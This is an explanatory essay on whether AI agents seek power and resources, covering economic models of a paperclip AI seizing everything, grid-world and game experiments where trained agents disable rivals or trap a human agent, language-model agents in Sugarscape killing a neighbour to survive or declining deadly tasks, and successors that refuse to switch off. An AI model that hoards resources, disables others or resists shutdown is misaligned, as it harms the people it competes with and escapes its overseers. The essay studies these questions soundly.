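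### An economy run by strength

In an ordinary economic model, people start with property and exchange it voluntarily. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) instead models an economy in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The stock of goods is fixed, and everyone knows the ranking of agents from strongest to weakest. Each agent has its own tastes and a limit on how much it can consume.

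A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent can get something it wants by taking it from a weaker agent or from the goods nobody holds. Suppose the goods are houses, with one for each agent, and no agent can use more than one. The strongest agent takes its favourite house, the next strongest takes its favourite of those left, and so on. Any other division is unstable because some agents lack the house they would have chosen in this order, and the strongest of them can take that house from a weaker agent.

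Piccione and Rubinstein show that a market can give the same result as the jungle. In their example, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, and the merchants own different amounts of gold and want only houses. The merchants choose houses in order of wealth, richest first, just as agents in the jungle choose in order of strength.

Under standard assumptions about tastes, the jungle equilibrium is also efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The strongest agent already has the best bundle it could have, so changing that bundle would harm it. The second strongest has the best of what remains, so the same is true of its bundle, and so on down to the weakest. Efficiency in this sense is a low standard, because it allows the weakest agent to have nothing if giving it anything would mean taking something from a stronger one.

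The limit on consumption determines how much weaker agents get. If 100 sacks of grain are available and each of three agents can eat 40, the strongest two take 40 each and the weakest gets 20. If the strongest can use any amount, it takes all 100, an equilibrium that Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge is uninteresting. They defend the limits by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much, and that the desire for ever more wealth has other sources, such as status and influence, which need a different model. An AI that makes paperclips has no such physical limit, so the case without limits is the one that matters for AI.

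Even a limit may not protect the weak once agents produce goods. In his own concluding remarks, Piccione describes an economy with two agents and several ways of producing everything the stronger one wants. The stronger agent has no reason to choose the way that leaves the most for the weaker one. In a made-up case, it could heat its house equally well with coal, which nobody else wants, or with timber that its neighbour needs for a roof. It might burn the timber. This indifference is like the tie in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's first theorem, where an agent may use up a region but doesn't have to.

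The jungle is an extreme version of the earlier choice between trading and seizing. Taking uses no resources, destroys nothing and always succeeds against a weaker agent, so no agent has a reason to trade for what it can take. The definition of equilibrium also doesn't let weaker agents combine against a stronger one. Piccione and Rubinstein leave out these complications to keep their model close to the textbook one. In his own closing remarks, Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise about what economics students learn to admire in markets, and says he isn't recommending the jungle. He also notes that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker side may hand over its goods without resistance. That would avoid the damage from fighting, but the weaker side would still lose its goods.

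Strength can take nonviolent forms. In a later book chapter with the same title, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) include rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm among the forms of power that decide who gets what. This makes the model easier to apply to software, which lacks physical strength but might be very persuasive.

### A paperclip maker with its own control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017; NBER working paper, 2018; *AI & Society*, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans places a paperclip-making AI in a "jungle" economy, where people are ranked by strength from 0 to 1 and an agent can take from everyone weaker at once. If the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Gans calls the proof trivial. The interesting question is how the AI would come to meet both conditions.

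The AI might not be able to use every resource at first. Paperclips require particular metals, so once the AI has enough of those metals, timber is no help. The AI can spend resources on research that lets it turn more kinds of things into paperclips. It keeps doing so until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit usable, or until it can use everything.

The AI also starts with a strength of 0 and has to pay for more. Suppose reaching strength y costs c(y), and a person of strength s owns f(s). The AI then chooses y to maximise what it has left after paying:

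(the sum of f(s) for all s from 0 to y) − c(y).

If, at every level of strength, f(s) is greater than the resources needed for the next bit of strength, the AI goes to y = 1 and takes everything. For example, suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly over all strengths. If c(y) is 40y², the AI goes to y = 1 and has 60 units left. If c(y) is 80y², it stops at y = 0.625 with about 31 units left, and the strongest three-eighths of people keep what they own.

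Each step must also require no more resources than the AI has already taken. The AI begins with nothing, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain how the AI gets started by supposing it can persuade people or sell them services.

So far, Gans has derived the disaster that Bostrom described. He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in it. His reason is the division of labour, since a specialist should learn its task faster and better than a paperclip maker that does everything itself.

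Under these assumptions, the paperclip maker has a control problem with the strength specialist, which has a different goal, wants more than the paperclip maker owns, and would be stronger. Once switched on, the specialist would spend everything, including the paperclip maker's resources, on gaining more strength, and no paperclips would result. The paperclip maker therefore never switches it on. The paperclip maker can safely switch on a metallurgy specialist, because that specialist has no strength and the paperclip maker can withhold resources from it. The metallurgist won't build a strength specialist either, because it would face the same control problem.

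Gans concludes that such machines would get resources only through voluntary trade, so people could not be worse off because of them. Even if the machines only trade voluntarily, they could still leave some people worse off. A machine that buys a great deal of steel benefits the sellers but raises the price for everyone else who needs steel.

The more serious objections concern the two assumptions. If the AI can enlarge its own powers and keep its goal, it never has to create a rival. Gans accepts this and says his paper cannot settle whether a machine that reprograms itself can commit its later self to its original goal. In a column the following year, *AI and the paperclip problem*, he says again that Bostrom's disaster is possible if AIs can simply improve themselves. He thinks the greater risk may be that a person deliberately builds a machine to gain power and succeeds.

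The AI might also build a stronger successor and give it the goal of getting resources for the paperclip maker. Gans argues that the two would still conflict. The successor should switch itself off once it has gathered enough, but it can never be certain that the paperclip maker won't need it again. Because switching off is irreversible, it stays on and keeps building its strength with resources that the paperclip maker would rather turn into paperclips.

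This reply shows that the arrangement might go wrong, which isn't enough to make a paperclip maker refuse. Gans says in the column that the danger returns if AIs can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence", but it would return with far less confidence than that. Suppose the AI can make a million paperclips if it leaves things as they are, a trillion if it builds a successor that stays loyal, and none if the successor turns out disloyal. A risk-neutral AI should build the successor if the chance of loyalty is above one in a million. Gans's result holds because his specialist wants only power, which makes that chance zero.

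Someone who is unsure whether a powerful machine would share human values can wait for other people to finish the work, since they want roughly the same thing. A paperclip maker can't expect anyone else to fill the world with paperclips. But its problem may be easier, because copying a goal that already exists as code should be easier than writing down human values. That depends on how the paperclip maker works inside. A goal in a separate, reusable piece of code is easy to hand on, while one spread through the whole system may change when anything else does.

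### Two agents on a grid

Gans assumes a conflict of interest and asks how a machine would respond. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, looked for conflict between agents whose final goals are unrelated. They extended POWER to a world with two agents. POWER is the value an optimal agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible goals.

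One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent learns first, finding the best policy for each of many randomly chosen reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best policy against it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed. The human agent's POWER is how well its frozen policies do, on average, once the AI agent has learned. The AI agent's POWER is how well its own policies do against the frozen human agent.

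Both agents move at the same time on a small grid. Harris and Suo calculate each agent's POWER for every pair of positions and measure how the two correlate. A correlation of 1 means that the positions rank in the same order of value for both agents. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, which Harris and Suo call instrumental misalignment.

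On a three-by-three grid, agents with identical goals had a correlation of 1. When their goals were independent, so that one agent's rewards revealed nothing about the other's, the correlation was about −0.5. The human agent had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner with few moves available. In further runs, the agents' goals were identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The negative correlation disappeared only when that probability reached about 0.2.

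Harris and Suo then used a maze with 31 open cells and kept the goals independent. In one version, the agents could pass through each other and stand in the same cell, while in the other they could not, so an agent could block a corridor. They tried both versions with short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) and far-sighted ones (discount factor 0.99).

| Agents | Correlation when they can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
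|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap made short-sighted agents' interests more aligned. Agents in neighbouring cells now limited each other's moves, which lowered both agents' POWER and gave them a common interest in keeping apart. When overlap was allowed, the human agent had more POWER with the AI agent beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with the AI agent further away at a junction (0.653). When overlap was forbidden, the human agent had less POWER with the AI agent in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the AI agent in the corridor was in the way.

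The same rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI agent near the entrance can shut the human agent in. The AI agent had its highest POWER in exactly the positions where it could do this, although nothing in its rewards favoured trapping anyone. The human agent's POWER was much lower in those positions. Harris and Suo report that this effect appeared rather suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

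The corridor is better evidence of conflict than the correlations from the versions without blocking. In all these experiments, an agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, so when the AI agent moves, it changes the rewards the human agent can get, even from far away. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and they could pass through each other, neither one's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be zero. Without blocking, then, the conflict comes from giving each agent preferences about where the other one is. Blocking adds a second source of conflict that is easier to recognise in the real world, where two parties often need the same passage.

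The human agent also never learns to avoid the dead end, and it can't retaliate or offer anything in exchange for leaving the corridor open. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs from particular examples. They expect the misalignment to be robust but say it needs more systematic study. In early tests, the outcome depended fairly strongly on how the AI agent moved while the human agent was learning. A human agent that had learned against a predictable AI agent was easier to exploit than one that had learned against random moves.

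### Taking turns

By contrast, a program that takes turns was the clear winner in a series of computer tournaments where programs divide scarce resources. Programs that hoarded did badly against advanced turn-takers. The tournaments were modelled on those of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited people to submit programs to play each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The organiser of the newer tournaments concluded that instrumental reasoning does not lead to hoarding, and that those who agree with Bostrom should produce a hoarding strategy that can win.

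The organiser presents the winning strategy as new and too complicated to carry out without a computer, but the general idea is older. *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) studies identical agents that repeatedly choose among identical resources, and describes an earlier scheme for two agents and one resource. Both agents choose at random until their choices differ. They can then use that difference to tell themselves apart and follow a convention about who gets the resource from then on.

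Turn-taking is easy to sustain between equally strong agents. In a variation on the earlier example, suppose two agents take turns with the 100 units, so each averages 50 a round, and a fight still destroys 40. A single attack gives an agent more on average only if 60p > 50, where p is its chance of winning, so p must be above about 0.83. Equally strong agents each win half the time, so neither should attack, even without the threat of retaliation.

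One reader objected that the players in the tournaments were too similar. The reader argued that someone born strong, clever and powerful, such as a Pharaoh of Egypt, could hoard successfully against any group of turn-takers, without any malice, and that the strongest AI could do the same. Another reader thought that a limited game couldn't show much about a superintelligence, which might find actions that the game's rules don't include. Both objections count against the claim that the tournaments refute Bostrom. He had already said that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile when competitors are similarly strong, so a contest among equals tests an exception he had allowed for.

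But hoarding isn't always worthwhile, even for a stronger agent. An agent that wins 90% of its fights expects 54 units from attacking, slightly more than the 50 it gets by taking turns. If the discount factor is again 0.9 and the victim then refuses to cooperate for a single round, the agent gives up turns worth 95 units to gain those 54. The Pharaoh can ignore this only if he doesn't need the farmers' cooperation to bring in the harvest, or if he can force them to work. Following a computer's advice about whose turn it is means giving up some personal autonomy, and the tournament organiser concluded that people who refuse to give it up might be the ones in danger.

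## What trained agents do in simple games with scarce resources

People wrote the hoarding and turn-taking programs that competed in those tournaments, but agents trained by reinforcement learning discover for themselves whether to hoard, share or fight. Since 2017, researchers have put such agents, and more recently language models, into small games with scarce apples, boxes or food. In several of these games, agents seized things or disabled rivals even though they got no direct reward for doing so.

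Such a result has three possible explanations. The designers may have made the resource step almost the only way to earn reward, so the agent had little to discover. The agent may have found the step even though it could have earned reward in other ways, which is the case that matters for instrumental convergence. Or the behaviour may be exploration noise, because a learning agent tries actions at random to find out what they do.

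Researchers can rule out noise by comparing the trained agent with one that acts at random, or by checking whether the agent takes the step more often when it is worth more. They can tell whether the step was forced or discovered by removing or penalising it and measuring how much reward the agent still earns.

### Apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents share a small grid with apples. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent from the game. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

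Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment. Training lasted 40 million steps. The agents chose among their eight actions at random all of the time at the start of training and a tenth of the time by the end.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. The agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was short. A made-up example shows why. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every two steps, needs ten steps to hit its rival twice, and then has 25 steps alone. If 0.4 apples grow per step, the agent gets 0.2 per step when it shares and 0.4 when it is alone, so it gives up 2 apples while fighting and gains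 5 extra while its rival is gone. If one apple grows per step, both agents can already collect at full speed, so an agent that fights loses 5 apples and gains nothing.

Patience made the agents more aggressive, as it did in the king-march example, because an agent has to aim at its rival before it can get the extra apples. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to fight. Agents with larger networks also fought more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill in this game, and wolves with larger networks cooperated more. In both games, greater capability helped agents learn whichever profitable strategy was harder to carry out, which was fighting in the first and cooperating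 in the second.

Random firing cannot explain these differences, because its rate is the same whether apples are scarce or plentiful. An agent that never chose the beam would still fire it by chance about once in 80 steps at the end of training. The agents also used the beam more when removal lasted longer and gave them more time alone, which is evidence that they used it as a means to getting apples.

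The agents could also earn reward without fighting, but the beam was the only tool in the game. Without it, an agent could only try to get a larger share of the slowly growing apples by being quicker. Leibo and colleagues did not report a version with a second tool, such as a way to plant apples. Such a version would show whether agents choose fighting over an alternative or just use whatever tool they have. Researchers still use the game, and in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) language models write the policies for a version with about 120 places where apples grow.

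### Guarding a patch that can die

Apples in Gathering always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game where they grow back only if other apples remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
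|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Agents again earn reward only for apples and learn separately with deep Q-networks. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover.

Groups did much worse at first. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around, collected what they found and learned not to use the beam. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map in every episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to hit one another when apples were very scarce, and later even when apples were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level because some agents were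 always out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back.

Random exploration can't explain this return to fighting, because the agents' random actions only became rarer during training. The earlier decline in beam use is weaker evidence of learning, since the drop in random actions would have caused some of it anyway. When Perolat and colleagues ran the game with the beam disabled, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. Fighting therefore protected the stock, although this result doesn't show that any agent fought for that purpose.

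In a better test of exclusion, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples than they did. Its territory usually stayed healthy while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map. When all twelve had the beam and each region of the map had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls.

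Perolat and colleagues then compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't. Late in training, whatever the others did, an agent did better by using the beam, so the stable outcome was for everyone to fight. The group would have collected the most with seven peaceful agents and five fighters.

The agents learned on their own to claim territory, but they had few alternatives. Leaving apples to regrow is pointless if another agent will take them, and as Perolat and colleagues point out, these agents could not bargain or appeal to an authority. The experiments did not test whether the agents would still exclude others if they could make binding agreements.

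### Boxes, ramps and a trap

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, a well-known case of agents learning to use objects without being directly rewarded for it. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider earns 1 if all hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. Agents also lose reward for going far outside the play area. They can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

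An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. The agents trained by self-play, meaning that both teams improved by playing against each other, and six strategies appeared in turn:

- Hiders ran and seekers chased them.
- After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
- After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
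- About 10 million episodes later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them before building.
- After 380 million episodes in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, using a quirk of the simulated physics.
- Hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites building these shelters as an instrumental goal that made the agents more powerful. That description fits because the hiders build while they earn no reward, and locking a ramp helps them only by keeping it from the seekers.

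Hiders could at first stay out of sight in other ways, but these stopped working as the seekers improved. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages appeared, and the hiders ran away behind boxes that they used as moving shields. The reward was the same, so whether agents seized and locked objects depended on their surroundings and opponents. Baker and colleagues also trained agents only to explore. These agents moved boxes a lot when their reward counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted everything in view, so exploration by itself is a poor explanation for the shelters.

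The locking rule is another reason for caution, because it prevents a rival from undoing a seizure. If seekers could unlock what hiders had locked, removing the ramps might not be worth the hiders' time. Baker and colleagues do not report testing this, though they did find that giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, could make learning far slower.

One variant comes closer to testing whether agents weaken rivals when they have other options. Seekers earned 3 for each food pellet they collected, and hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the three hiders pushed the two seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with long boxes. The designers had not set out to make this the only solution. But the rewards were zero-sum, and the rules kept the seekers still for 100 steps while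 the hiders pushed them. A fairer test would let the seekers resist and would reward the hiders for collecting food themselves.

In a different variant, hiders got food of their own, which appeared at changing places in the middle of the area. When the food region was a fifth as wide as the area, they learned to build a fort around the whole region. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. These agents did not enclose as much territory as they could, perhaps because the larger fort was not worth the work or because they never learned to build it.

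### Story games with a power score

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, measures power in 134 text-based games where the player chooses what a character does next. Annotations for each scene record changes in the character's money, physical capacity, social influence and effect on others' wellbeing, as well as acts such as stealing and deception. An agent's power score is the sum of these four kinds of power over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

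*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of these games. One was trained with reinforcement learning to maximise game points. Another, designed by Pan and colleagues, was penalised during training for choices that a classifier labelled harmful or power-seeking. Two more were prompted versions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and one of their prompts included an instruction to behave ethically. Power scores are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

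| Agent | Points | All power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 151 |
| Trained for points with a penalty for harm and power | 27.7 | 106 | 113 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 103 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |

The agent trained for points collected far more power than the random agent, which is the control for noise. The penalised agent, which is roughly the control for forced steps, kept about 93% of the points but lost nine tenths of the extra power. Most of the extra power was therefore not needed for the score, at least once an agent had learned another way through the games. Some of it may have been a by-product of choices the agent made for other reasons.

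Adding up power over a whole playthrough can also mislead, because an agent that gets further into a story passes through more scenes and has more chances to gain money or influence. The agent trained for points also scored above the random agent on every kind of unethical act, from spying to killing, as expected if its playthroughs were longer. Dividing each score by the number of scenes would test this, but the comparison gives only totals.

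The language models look restrained, but they scored hardly more points than random choice, so their behavior gives little evidence about what a capable player would do. Mujtaba and colleagues chose a small open model so that others could repeat the work, whereas Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4.

Mujtaba and colleagues steered an already trained agent by combining its choices with those of classifiers that predict which actions are harmful. Giving both equal weight cut the power score to about 96 but also cut the points to 15.6. On these scores, the penalty during training gave a much better trade-off between power and points, but steering lets a user change the target without retraining the agent.

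### Language models that can starve

Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in 1996, is a simulated grid world where simple agents gather food and die if they run out. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a similar world. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies if its energy runs out. It can also give energy to other agents, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal, and nobody trained the models on the task.

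In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami told the agent in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at half.

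They conclude that language models absorb survival habits from human writing, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. They do not state how many trials they ran, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth and the reported spreads fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

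This is the clearest case of the designers forcing a step. With no food on the grid, the agent could gain energy only by killing its neighbour or receiving a gift, and the prompt named killing as a way to get energy. Changing the wording from "attack and kill" to "attack" made little difference, but Masumori and Ikegami did not test the two most informative conditions. They could have let attacks kill without yielding energy, to see whether the models attacked for the energy, or put food a few steps away. In their larger simulations, which contained food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally.

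Even if the agents attacked in order to survive, the attacks did not serve a goal that anyone had set. In a separate test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Refusals are hard to interpret because an agent that expects to die on the way may also expect to fail at the task.

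Some agents stopped gathering. In a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a world with more ways to get resources than Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test. Its 100 language-model agents need both sugar and spice, and can gather them, trade for them, or agree to a trade and then not hand over what they promised.

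### Taking too much from a shared pool

Many recent studies use GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest from a shared fishery, pasture or river. Under the rules in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the pool holds up to 100 units. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds, and the instructions tell each agent to maximise its own harvest over the long run.

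With five agents, each can take 10 units a round indefinitely, because the 50 that remain double back to 100. Each then collects 120 units over 12 rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, the pool is empty and each ends with 20. If one agent takes all the rest while the other four take 10 each, it gets 60, half of what it would have collected by taking 10 every round. An agent has no reason to leave anything only if it expects the others to empty the pool.

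When Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024, most groups of language models failed to preserve the shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and notes that agents preserved shared resources better when they were made to consider those consequences explicitly. On this account, the models took too much by mistake. In Gathering, by contrast, patience and larger networks led to more aggression, because an agent gains apples by removing its rival. An agent that takes too much in GovSim destroys its own future income.

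We can call overuse a mistake only if we know that the agents could have used less and would have done better as a result. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language models sharing an energy supply, includes two controls for this. It gives agents an abundant supply for comparison, and it checks that the shared supply could have lasted by calculating what a single planner would do.

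Scarcity does not always lead to conflict among language models. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy to do jobs and to decide what to do. Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round reduced the average energy agents spent, mostly because they spent less on deciding. Two of the agents also became more efficient in the cooperative setting.

In one version of GovSim, five agents propose laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws can fine an agent for taking too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that making laws helped groups survive when the pool could support all five agents, but not when it couldn't. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, and then voted them down. By contrast, Perolat and colleagues'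 trained apple harvesters kept their apples growing by repeatedly removing one another, without any law or concern for the group.

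## How training can turn a means into an end

An optimal agent stops gathering a resource once more of it no longer helps, as the agent in the growth model did when it switched from building capital to making paperclips. A trained agent may keep gathering it even when it can't use any more. This can happen if the resource was useful in every situation the agent met during training, because the agent then had no chance to learn when to stop. It can also happen if the people who gave feedback liked seeing the agent acquire the resource and so rewarded it for doing that.

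### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a maze game with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent picks up a key by reaching it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

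The agent learned from images of 100,000 randomly generated mazes over 200 million steps. These training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and "collect every key" was a good rule. The test mazes, which the agent never saw during training, had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues report much lower rewards in the test mazes than in training, but they don't count the surplus keys, so the evidence for over-collecting is mostly their description of the agents' behavior.

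Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. They suggest that the agents learned to collect keys because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest and is associated with reward in training.

This experiment was published in 2022 and used small networks trained from scratch on an arcade game, but the result has held up in a later version. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game on a small grid, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They also mixed some test-like mazes into training. With ordinary training, the agents kept putting keys first until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. In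 another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents ran to the end of a level instead of to a coin, and moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to greatly reduce the error.

The habit can survive a few counterexamples in training. Suppose it halves an agent's reward in mazes with many keys, and one training maze in 1,000 is of this kind. The habit then lowers the average reward by only 0.05%, which training may never correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training that stops within some margin of the best average reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, as long as the share of levels where doing so lowers the reward is no larger than that margin.

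Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. A maze where the agent wastes time on useless keys has high regret, so the agent should train on more mazes like it. This helped in most cases, but the practical version of the method had trouble with the keys-and-chests game. It estimates the best possible score from the best score any agent has achieved on that level so far. Agents rarely do well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the method fails to select the mazes that would correct the agent. One such method did worse than choosing mazes at random. The same method worked once the researchers calculated the best score exactly, even when only one maze in 100,000 could reveal that the agent was pursuing keys for their own sake.

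A habit can also make an agent ignore a resource it needs. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. During training, the agent always starts near the key, so it already has the key whenever it is further along the corridor. It can learn to judge from its position alone whether it has the key. If it then starts at the door end, it tries to open the door without fetching the key.

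Collecting keys does not show that the agents in the maze value them, because the behavior may not reflect any goal represented inside the agents. Langosco and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the coin game when they compared an agent's behavior with the part of its network that estimates future reward. The estimate was highest at the wall that normally marks the end of a level. When they made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place with the highest estimate.

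### Feedback that rewards a promising position

The reward in the key game was correct because the agent received it only for chests. Many systems instead learn their reward from people, who compare two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that function.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who judge a clip of an agent's behavior partly by where it leaves the agent. Someone who sees a robot end a clip with a full store of steel may prefer that clip because they expect the robot to make paperclips next. Holding the steel earns no reward, but it has high value, meaning expected later reward. A common algorithm for learning rewards from such preferences assumes that people count only the reward inside the clip. If they also count what they expect afterwards,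 the learned reward depends on which clips they saw. An action can rank higher just because it appeared more often in clips that ended somewhere promising.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do in an example with three states. The numbers below come from that example, but the story about steel is made up.

- The agent waits for steel, with a reward of 0. At each step, it can decline steel or try to get some, which works with probability ε = 1/15.
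- Once it has steel, it pays 1 per step for storage, so the reward is −1. It can keep the steel or turn it into paperclips.
- Selling the paperclips earns M = 20, after which the agent goes back to waiting.

The best policy is to get steel whenever possible and use it at once. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them waiting, and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. In general, the best average per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy is to get steel and keep it forever, which earns −1 per step.

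Having steel saves the agent an average wait of 15 steps, each worth 1.12, so its value is about 16.76 higher than that of waiting. The value of the sale state is about 18.88 higher than that of waiting. Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

learned reward = (1 − β)r + βV

β is the degree of conflation, which is 0 when the learned reward is correct and 1 when the learned reward is the value. The definition ignores adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number, because neither changes which policy is best. The table sets the value of waiting to 0.

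| β | Learned reward for holding steel | Learned average if the agent uses the steel | Learned average if it keeps the steel | True average under the policy it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The error does no harm until β reaches about 0.126. Above that, the agent hoards steel and the true average falls from 1.12 to −1, the lowest possible. The learned reward for a sale is still close to 20, but the agent can make a sale only once every 17 steps on average, while it can collect the reward for holding steel at every step.

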